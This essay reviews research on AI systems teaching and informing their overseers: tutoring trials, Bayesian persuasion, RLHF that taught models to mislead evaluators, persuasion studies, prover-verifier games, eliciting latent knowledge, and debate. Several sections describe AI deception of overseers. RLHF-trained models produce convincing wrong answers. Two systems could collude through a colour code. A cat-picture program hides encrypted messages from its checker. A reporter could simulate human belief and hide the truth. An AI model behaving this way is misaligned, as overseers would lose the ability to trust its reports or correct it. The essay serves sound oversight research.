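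The class figure has a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true effect could be very small. The treatment also included more than software. An instructor who designs a new tool has to think hard about where students get stuck, and that alone might improve the course. Li and colleagues say they had too few classes to tell which tools worked.

### Why some tutors raise unaided performance

A chatbot that does students' work for them can raise their scores while they have it and lower them afterwards. Withholding the answers seems to prevent the harm, but it did not raise test scores in the Turkish study, so the tutors that did raise them probably did something more.

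One possibility is that they got students to do useful work they would otherwise have skipped. Medly assigned an activity each week, had pupils write out exam answers and marked them, while the comparison group revised however it liked. In the Turkish study, the comparison group spent the same sessions practising, so the hint-giving chatbot had less to add. Chung and colleagues' analysis of the Taipei study suggests that adaptive problems helped mainly by keeping students engaged. The university where grades fell also fits this explanation, because students there did much less on the course website and may have used the tutor in place of the course.

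Li and colleagues' trial fits less well, since exam scores rose with no measurable change in engagement. But they measured engagement differently in each class, often by attendance, and could easily have missed extra practice at home. They think scores rose because instructors know their students and can design tools to suit them. That may have helped, but it can't be necessary, because students also learned more with the Medly and Taipei systems, which came from central teams.

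The trials may disagree partly because they measured different things. Final grades can include coursework and participation as well as exams, so a student who stops taking part may get a lower grade without having learned less. Li and colleagues used only exam scores. This can't explain the Turkish result, which comes from a test.

Reviews of the wider research also find mixed results. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found clear gains while students had access to AI and mixed effects without it. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), an updated review of 52 studies found that students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice than when they used it to complete their work, but neither use helped consistently.

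*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) describes a study in which 40% to 47% of students left to work independently never used the AI tutor. Simulated students attend every lesson, so a tutor trained on them gets no practice at persuading real students to use it.

All the trials with human learners covered material that teachers already knew, such as school maths, introductory physics and Python, so someone could write the exam and catch the tutor's mistakes. In the UK trial, the supervising tutors were able to find five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts because they knew the maths. Macina and colleagues' training also needs correct answers to the test problems and a judge that can recognise a false statement. If an AI system had to teach its overseers something that only it knew, they would have neither an answer key nor a reliable judge.

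## Rewarding understanding rather than agreement

Without an answer key, the easiest thing to reward is the student's approval. An overseer learning from an AI system can always say whether she found its explanation convincing, even if she can't tell whether it was correct. But the system can win her agreement without improving her judgment, even if it says only true things.

### The honest prosecutor

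*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result truthfully.

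With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can double that by choosing an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant with an incriminating result is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

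| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 70% |
| Complete | 30% | 100% |

The prosecutor can't get the judge to convict more than 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her belief that the defendant is guilty, averaged over all the results she might hear, must equal the 30% she started with. If her belief reached 50% in more than 60 cases out of 100, the average would exceed 30%. The prosecutor reaches the 60% limit by leaving her certain of the defendant's innocence whenever she acquits and exactly 50% sure of his guilt whenever she convicts.

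The judge's verdicts are no more accurate than before. Without an investigation she wrongly freed 30 of every 100 defendants, and now she wrongly convicts 30. Her beliefs have improved a little, since her average uncertainty about a defendant has fallen from 0.88 bits to 0.6. So whether the prosecutor has taught her anything depends on the test. He gets no credit if the test scores her verdicts, but about a third of the credit that a complete investigation would earn if it scores the probabilities she assigns.

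In the game with the hidden sticks, judges could protect themselves by distrusting weak evidence. This judge already allows perfectly for the prosecutor's motives, but that doesn't help her, because he isn't hiding anything. His advantage comes from choosing what to find out. In an earlier version of the paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) point out that he must be able both to remain partly ignorant and to commit to disclosing whatever he learns. An AI system that chose which tests to run on its own code and honestly reported every result could have the same advantage.

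If the prosecutor were paid for correct verdicts, he would instead run the complete investigation. When the judge's probability of guilt is μ, her chance of being right is the larger of μ and 1 − μ, which is 70% at her starting belief and 100% if she is certain either way. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for the speaker when his payoff is convex in the listener's belief, meaning that spreading her beliefs towards the extremes never lowers his average payoff. When his payoff is concave, disclosing nothing is best.

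A forum post by an economist, also called *Bayesian persuasion*, connects this model with worries about persuasive AI. One difficulty raised in the discussion there is that somebody must first list the possible states of the world, which is practically impossible for most questions. Somebody must also find out which verdicts were right, and a court that could do that routinely would not need the prosecutor's help.

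### Training that raised approval

Developers have often trained language models with a reward closer to the prosecutor's original one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer correct answers, this should make the answers more correct, but it could also make them more convincing without making them more correct.

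Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two models of about 7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers could check both models' work independently, because several people without a time limit had already settled the answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with 34 tests on average.

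For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate human raters, who had checked each program with two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

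After training, 45 people judged the models' work. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and they earned more if they judged correctly.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
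| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. When the reward was based on judgments of arguments, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The evaluators used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions and spent slightly longer than before on programs, so they hadn't become careless.

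Unlike Saha and colleagues' misleading teachers, these models were not told to mislead anyone. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and used better-chosen or more plausibly invented evidence. The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, although those tests were not used in training. In one case, the evaluator rejected the earlier model's program at the first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests that missed the errors.

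Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning itself. But rewarding correctness requires knowing the correct answers, which an overseer may not know.

Evaluators with an hour for each program would probably have caught more of the mistakes, and the percentages are a poor guide to how often current models mislead people. But the incentive doesn't depend on the size of the model. A reward for approval favours convincing the rater whenever that is easier than finding the right answer.

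### Persuading with many claims

In later experiments with much stronger models, people still had trouble telling true claims from false ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, University of Oxford and UK AISI, first appeared June 2026) describes four experiments. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again.

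The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, although they had chosen the policies themselves and had eight hours of paid preparation on average. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

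The AI systems' advantage probably came from the amount of information they gave. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and message length, their lead over the debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

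Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract each claim and check its accuracy through web searches. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Rewarding a tutor for how much students think they have learned would therefore do little to discourage false claims.

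Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how much people learned. Someone who has heard 37 claims about a policy, most of them true, might understand it much better and have good reason to change her mind, or she might remember none of them. The researchers consider both possibilities, but they would have needed to quiz people on the arguments for and against each policy to tell them apart. When they contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They therefore measured how long the agreement lasted, but not whether people remembered any facts.

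In the part of the study that tested teaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, so they had apparently picked up some of its method. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. They may have understood what the AI did but been unable to type fast enough to do it themselves.

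### Armstrong's exam

*True understanding comes from passing exams* (Stuart Armstrong, 2017) proposes rewarding an AI system only if a person can answer questions about the subject after talking to it. Armstrong thinks it is not that hard, at least in concept, to get a true statement from an AI system, because it can report some formal property of its model of the world. But the statement may mislead people. For example, the system could truthfully say that a plan would reduce cancer when the plan would do so only by killing everyone. The statement may also be incomprehensible, like a forecast about the ratios of several obscure proteins.

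If the exam had a few known questions, the system could get the person to memorise the answers. Armstrong instead uses one yes-or-no question, drawn at random from an enormous list after the briefing. Suppose the list has a million questions, half of which are the negations of the other half. Somebody who memorises the answers to 1,000 questions can also answer their negations, which covers 2,000 questions. She has to guess the rest, so her chance of passing is 50.1%.

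Most questions on such a list would be as technical as the forecast about proteins. A second AI system, which Armstrong compares to an exam invigilator, therefore rewords the question so that the person can understand it. Both systems receive a reward if she answers correctly. This reward encourages the second system to write clearly, but it also encourages cheating. If the second system had access to the answer, it could put a hint in the wording. If it could talk with her at length, it could work out what the other system had told her and then tell her how to answer.

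The full procedure prevents this by controlling what each system knows:

1. Both systems start with the same beliefs about the subject, P.
2. The exam's designers choose questions whose answers are close to 50-50 according to P. For every question, they also include its negation.
3. The briefing system receives new evidence, which changes its beliefs to P′. It talks with the person and tries to get her to understand P′.
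4. The designers draw a question at random. The invigilator, which knows only P and can't interact with the person, rewords it.
5. The person answers yes or no.

If the subject is a proposed dam, one question might be whether the reservoir will be more than half full after five years. Under P, the chances are even, so the invigilator has no answer to give away. A little evidence about rainfall could settle the question, so someone who has understood the new evidence should do better than chance. Each question is also paired with its negation. Otherwise, if 99% of the answers were "no", the briefing system could tell the person it briefs to say "no" every time. With the negations included, she would be right exactly half the time.

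Holding an exam after every conversation would be tedious, so Armstrong makes exams rare and unannounced. If the designers decide at random after each briefing whether to hold one, the system can't behave better only in the conversations that are tested, because it can't know which those will be. The reward must also be large enough to justify the effort of a good briefing. Suppose that a good briefing raises the person's chance of passing from 50% to 90%, and that an exam follows one conversation in a hundred. The good briefing then adds only 0.4% of the reward on average, which may be too little to justify the effort. The designers can correct this by making the reward a hundred times larger.

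### Objections to the exam

Readers raised several objections under the post. One was that nobody had explained how to choose the questions. A list that covered everything the system believed about the dam might include thousands of questions about the water level on particular days and only a few about whether the dam would burst. A person could then pass without knowing that it would burst, or understand the danger and fail on the water levels. Armstrong agreed this was a problem and said he was thinking about it.

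A reader in the discussion also suggested having a third AI system write the questions. It would earn a reward if the invigilator put the odds near 50-50, the briefing system knew the answer and the person got it wrong. The reader saw that this system might write impossible questions instead of merely hard ones. It would find things the person doesn't know, but most of them could be unimportant.

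The exam also requires two systems that differ only in whether they have seen the new evidence. Designers could keep a copy of the briefing system from before it saw the evidence and use that as the invigilator. But if the system has since learned other things that belong in the shared starting point, designers would need a version of it that never existed. Armstrong thought this problem less serious, because his proposal at least describes the goal, which makes an implementation easier to find. With a language model, developers might still have to find every document that mentions the evidence, then repeat much of the training without those documents.

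The hardest objection to answer came from a reader who suggested that the system could pass the exam by compressing all the answers into a code that is easy to memorise but has nothing to do with understanding. Armstrong replied that people would have to work out the answers from the code in their heads, and that understanding helps them do this. This is often true, because it is much easier to remember that the valley gets little rain than to remember a thousand separate answers that follow from it.

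But the invigilator can make a code easy to use without knowing any answers. If every question about the dam depends on one of ten facts, the invigilator could begin each question with one of ten colours to show which fact matters, and word it so that "yes" always means the fact is true. The briefing system would only have to tell the person, "Blue, green and red are yes, and the rest are no." She could then answer every question correctly without knowing anything about dams. The two systems earn the same reward, so training them together could lead them to a code like this. The designers could make such a code harder to develop by using an invigilator that had never trained with the briefing system, much as a lesson for one student model can be tested on another.

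Somebody also has to decide which exam answers are right. If people don't know, the answers have to come from P′, the briefing system's own conclusions. The exam then measures whether the person has understood what the system believes, and if the system is wrong, a person who passes has learned its mistakes. The system must also reveal P′ honestly. Otherwise it could report a simpler set of beliefs, teach those, and collect the reward. Armstrong started from the premise that a system can report a formal property of its model, but a large neural network doesn't store its beliefs as a list of probabilities that anyone can read.

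The post describes no experiment. Macina and colleagues tested tutors in roughly this way, rewarding them when a student solved a new version of the problem, but only on school maths, where the researchers knew the answers.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to reward solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any mistakes.

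The researchers first trained a model with a reward only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but its written solutions grew longer, often worked through the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who were given 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

Kirchner and colleagues added a small language model, the verifier, to keep the solutions readable. It learns from labelled examples to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, then writes new solutions in one of two roles. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role, and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The verifier then trains again with the new solutions included, and the next round begins.

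The reward that worked best puts convincingness first. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, which the verifier scores 3, 1, −1 and −3, for an average of 0. If the top solution is correct, it earns a reward of 3. If the second is wrong, its reward is −1. The last two score below average, so each gets −1 even if it is correct. A correct but unconvincing solution therefore earns no more than a wrong one. Training went less well when the reward put correctness first, possibly because the two roles developed different styles and the verifier learned to recognise them.

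Ideally, the helpful prover would always be correct and the verifier would always accept its solutions (completeness). The verifier would also reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write (soundness). The researchers prove that both conditions hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof assumes that the prover could be any function, so it is only a guide to what training does with real networks.

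In practice, the verifier became harder to fool. When it was trained with a hundredth of the prover's computation, none of three kinds of attack beat it within 8,000 steps after the initial round. When it was trained with a thousandth, attacks could still beat it until the fourth round.

The benefit carried over to people, who had played no part in the training. Over the rounds of training, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but that result comes from a pilot study with a flawed design.

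The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that developers might avoid it by letting a model reason in whatever way works best and then having it write a separate proof for the reader.

The results also depended on how much smaller the verifier was than the prover. With a verifier that had used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training was unstable and produced weak provers. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. If the size difference does matter, developers would have to test the results on people to find a verifier that suits human readers, because nobody knows what size of model a person corresponds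 to.

Both this method and RLHF reward a model for convincing an evaluator. In this method, however, the verifier keeps training on solutions written to deceive it, and the prover's reward also depends on whether the solution is correct. Checking correctness again requires an answer key, at least during training. School maths problems have one, and Kirchner and colleagues left problems without known answers for future work.

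### Checking without understanding

A person can check a solution without understanding how to find it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97. If she then has to factor 8,633, she has learned nothing from the first answer about where to start, so her learning gain is zero. A person who understands long division can also miss a mistake in someone else's working if she has only 45 seconds to check it.

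Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish between explaining how a model reasoned and letting a reader verify its solution. They note that either is possible without the other, and argue that correctness matters more when the stakes are high. This is clearly right when the task is factoring a number, since a person who needs the factors doesn't need to know how the model found them.

This works because she knows exactly what a correct answer must do. But in Armstrong's cancer example, an overseer could check every step of the argument that a plan will reduce cancer, find no mistake, and approve a plan that kills everyone. The plan would reduce cancer, as the argument claimed, but the overseer wouldn't understand it well enough to ask what else it would do.

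Checking a solution can lead to understanding, though. A student who works through a legible proof line by line may well learn the method, and she has a better chance than with an unintelligible one. Kirchner and colleagues measured only how quickly and accurately people judged each solution, and adults checking school maths probably had little to learn from it. A better test would use a subject the readers don't know, and compare how much they learn from checking legible solutions with how much they learn from studying ordinary ones.

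## What alignment research needs teaching for

The argument that alignment research needs teaching starts from the overseer's position and has four premises:

1. Overseers will have to judge work by AI systems that know more about it than they do.
2. A true report on that work can still be incomprehensible or misleading.
3. Overseers therefore need systems that move their beliefs towards the truth, which takes more than avoiding false statements.
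4. Ordinary benchmarks score a system's own answers, so they neither train this ability nor measure it.

If all four premises are right, alignment researchers should train and test AI systems as teachers. Armstrong's plan to reduce cancer and the honest prosecutor both support the second premise. The fourth fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that their maths model's solutions became harder to read as its scores rose. The third is the most doubtful, because an overseer may need to know only whether a plan is safe, and a reliable "no" would tell her that without teaching her anything else about the plan.

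### A report to help the judge

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues define "informed oversight" as the problem of training a system to act in ways that help an overseer judge it accurately. They point out that the overseer can't solve this just by being more intelligent than the system. If a program writes a novel by copying an obscure one and rephrasing every sentence, a much more intelligent reader may never find the original.

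Their other example involves three programs. The first draws pictures of cats, and the second checks that the first isn't sending secret messages to the third. In an innocent picture, the last few bits of each pixel are random and barely affect how the picture looks. The first program can replace those bits with a message encrypted so that only the third can read it. The encrypted bits also look random, so the second program can't detect the message, however intelligent it is.

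Taylor and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the system should produce a report along with each piece of work. For the novel, the report could list the books it borrows from. The overseer could then compare the novel with those books, which is far easier than searching a library. The system should list its sources even when this lowers the novel's mark.

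It is hard to set the rewards so that the system does this. Suppose, for illustration, that an original novel earns 5 points, and a plagiarised one earns 8 if the overseer doesn't notice but only 2 if the report reveals the copying. Confessing earns more than hiding the copying only if an informative report earns a bonus of more than 6 points. But plagiarising and confessing then earns more than 8, so the system does best to copy a book and admit it. A system that writes an original novel deserves the bonus too, but the overseer can't tell an honest empty list from a dishonest one.

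Taylor and colleagues leave open how to train a system for both goals at once and what form the report should take. A list of sources would reveal plagiarism but not a hidden message, and nobody can design a report to reveal a kind of offence they haven't thought of. This supports the third premise, because a good teacher would bring up a problem the student didn't know to ask about.

### Saying what is so, or what a person would believe

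Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It operates locks and other devices in combinations too complicated for people to follow. A predictor within the system forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. They would therefore also approve a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a faked picture of it. To predict this picture, the predictor must have worked out that it would be fake, but the video doesn't reveal this.

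Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can train it on simple cases, where they are confident of what happened. But two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. If people ask whether the diamond is still in the vault, the two would answer as follows:

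| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the last case separates the human simulator from the direct translator, and people can't label it correctly because they don't know about the theft. Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 2 cases out of 100, a perfect simulator matches all 100 labels and a perfect translator matches 98, so training favours the simulator.

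The human simulator has an excellent student model, but it only tells people what they would have concluded anyway, so it can't correct a false belief. The direct translator can, but it also teaches people little. Christiano and colleagues want honest answers to questions that people already understand, which is less than the third premise requires. They note that people who hear that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

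### Why Christiano and colleagues don't rely on teaching people

Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants improve people's understanding by helping them study, run experiments and form new theories. Someone who had learned enough could then operate the vault herself and carry out tricks that an untaught observer would miss. She could label those cases correctly because she would know what she had done, and a reporter that simulated an untaught observer would get them wrong.

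Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and as helpful as they can be. They still think the plan could fail, because gradient descent, which trains the predictor, may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than people can, even with help. A network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. They want a solution that adds only a little to the compute needed for training, since they expect strong incentives to build powerful systems without it.

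On that budget, the assistants might be able to teach people only part of what the predictor has learned. A reporter could then answer as the best-taught people would. It would be right in every case those people could check, but it would miss a theft that corrupted the camera's memory through a transistor effect they hadn't been taught about.

Another strategy is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. But the best picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", so people who adopted it couldn't answer questions about either. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that simulates our universe from the aliens who run it. Matching its parts to everyday objects might take a few years, whereas discovering the program ourselves could have taken tens of thousands. Understanding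 something that somebody else has found is much less work than finding it, which is a good reason to have teachers. But Christiano and colleagues can't yet say how people would recognise a correct match in general.

This argument shows that teaching people may not be enough in the worst case. Teaching still helps, because each successful lesson adds cases that people can label. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject any method they can imagine failing, and they claim only that the difference in required resources is plausible. They also leave open the possibility that people doing science could learn anything that gradient descent can.

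The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a contest that drew 197 proposed solutions. A popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI model with some task, such as predicting what would happen next. This resembles training a tutor on how well another model does after the lesson, and it could fail in the same way, because the two models could develop a code. The reporter could hide information in its choice of words, though the designers could prevent this by allowing only short, fixed answers. It could also hide information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. These answers would help the second model but mislead people who took them literally.

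### Answering with an unreliable assistant

Researchers can't yet test oversight of a system that outperforms people at everything, but they can create a small version of the problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used tasks on which a language model had more relevant knowledge than the participants but less than experts. The participants could question the model as much as they liked but got no help from experts. The model, now very old, often made mistakes.

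One task consisted of exam questions, many on specialised subjects. In the other, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, which was too long to read in that time. Each question had four possible answers.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

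People and model together did better than either alone, so the participants were not just copying the model's answers. But the participants were often too confident. When Bowman and colleagues combined their exam answers in a vote weighted by confidence, the answers with the highest possible confidence, 99%, were right only 81% of the time. These figures come from four people per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who had scored far higher than the others without help.

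The participants don't seem to have learned much about the subjects they were asked about. They saw the correct answer after each question, yet their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first half of the questions and the second. Bowman and colleagues hadn't expected them to pick up reusable knowledge, because the questions were so varied. The participants did learn that the model was good at recalling facts and bad at arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, and that they could catch mistakes by asking about each possible answer separately.

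The participants first answered 100 questions with the model, then answered the last questions without help. Their accuracy was 18 points lower on the exam questions and 28 points lower on the stories when they worked alone. Nobody had tested them beforehand, so the results can't show whether the model taught them anything.

### What judges take from a debate

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and an overseer decides which one is right. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

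In an interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, described an ideal in which overseers can access everything the model knows. That ideal resembles teaching, and debate requires much less of the judge. In Barnes's holiday example, one debater recommends a destination, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't be ready in time. The first replies that a faster passport service would still cost less than flying to the alternative. The judge has to settle only that last point. If the opponent has looked for the weakest part of the case and the judge finds that it holds, she can trust the rest without examining it.

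Barnes also thinks debate is bad at getting some kinds of knowledge out of a model. A model may rely on a rule of thumb only because it worked throughout the training data. To check that it did, the judge would have to go through the data herself.

Most experiments on people leave out the training and measure how well judges do after a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time.

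| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a different question on the topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Debate clearly helped more than the single adviser, but the 16-point gain in the 2026 experiment probably overstates its benefit. The debate group started below chance, so answering again at random would have raised its score to about 50%. The comparison is also a little unfair to advisers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that an adviser looks worse than it should if it has to defend answers it wouldn't have chosen.

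In most of these conditions, judges answered the same question before and after the debate. They may have learned something about the topic, or just decided which debater sounded more convincing. The last row of the table comes closest to a test of learning. One of the topics was supersonic aircraft, which some participants believed had never existed. They might read a debate about US policy towards such aircraft in the 1970s, then answer whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The debate hadn't covered the accident, but someone who now believed that supersonic airliners had existed would be more likely to answer correctly.

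The result was too uncertain to show whether they had learned this. The 95% interval for their accuracy on the new question was 49% to 67%, which includes chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because these judges did about as well as those who answered the question under debate. But the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so most of the benefit could have disappeared. Even a clear success would have shown only that people learned one general fact and applied it a few minutes later.

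Carro and colleagues review earlier work in which debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were less consistent when everyone had the same information. This suggests that debaters can help simply by quoting the right passage to the judge, even if she learns nothing she could use on another text.

### Mathematics that outran its readers

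On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, selected from the model's attempts at roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). People can know that these proofs are valid without following them, but someone still has to understand the formal statement well enough to confirm that it matches the paper's claim, and know the field well enough to judge whether the result is new and important.

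For the other results, a reader has to understand the proof. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that it revised 14 others.

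Mathematicians also want to use the ideas in new work, and checking the results by computer doesn't help them do that. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". That is one reader's opinion of one paper, but OpenAI seems to recognise the problem. It plans workshops and conferences on understanding the results, and says future papers should have better explanations.

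The release shows that the first premise already holds in parts of mathematics. Because Lean checks the proof, readers can often find out whether a theorem is true without being taught, but they have to learn how the proof works if they want to build on the theorem.

### When a correct verdict is enough

Debate, Lean, and the vault described by Christiano and colleagues all suggest that an overseer can reach correct verdicts without learning much. In debate, she may not need to learn anything lasting. Her verdicts train the debaters, and if they reward honesty often enough, she doesn't need to be able to judge the next question alone, because two more debaters can help her with it.

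This objection defeats the third premise when the overseer knows which question to ask and can recognize a correct answer. People guarding a diamond, for example, know they want it to stay in the vault. But with a plan like Armstrong's for reducing cancer, the overseer may not think to ask about a side effect. An opponent in a debate could point out the side effect if it knew she would care. She would then need to understand enough to see why the side effect matters, so even debate needs some teaching, though perhaps only a few sentences about each plan.

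### Reading the knowledge out of the network

If researchers could find a model's knowledge inside its network, they wouldn't have to rely on the model's statements. This would be especially useful with a deceptive model. A tool that only detected whether the model was lying would require no teaching.

Even with a richer readout of a model, people would still have to understand it. Grandmasters could not have understood the chess concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero without positions that illustrated them. Christiano and colleagues expect a more general version of this difficulty, in which some of what a large model works out may not correspond to any human concept and may have no short explanation. Agentic interpretability addresses this problem by having the model help explain itself, but it relies on the model's cooperation.

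Interpretability is an alternative to teaching when people already have the concepts they need. When they don't, it provides material for teaching, but someone still has to teach them.

### AI systems as the overseers

Developers could also have AI systems judge the work, so that people wouldn't have to understand it. The evidence on how well they judge is mixed. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges with humanlike personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

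Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a second criticised or endorsed its solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. A single criticism was about as useful as a longer exchange. Five pairings are few, but the result suggests that even an AI overseer can accept a claim it should have checked.

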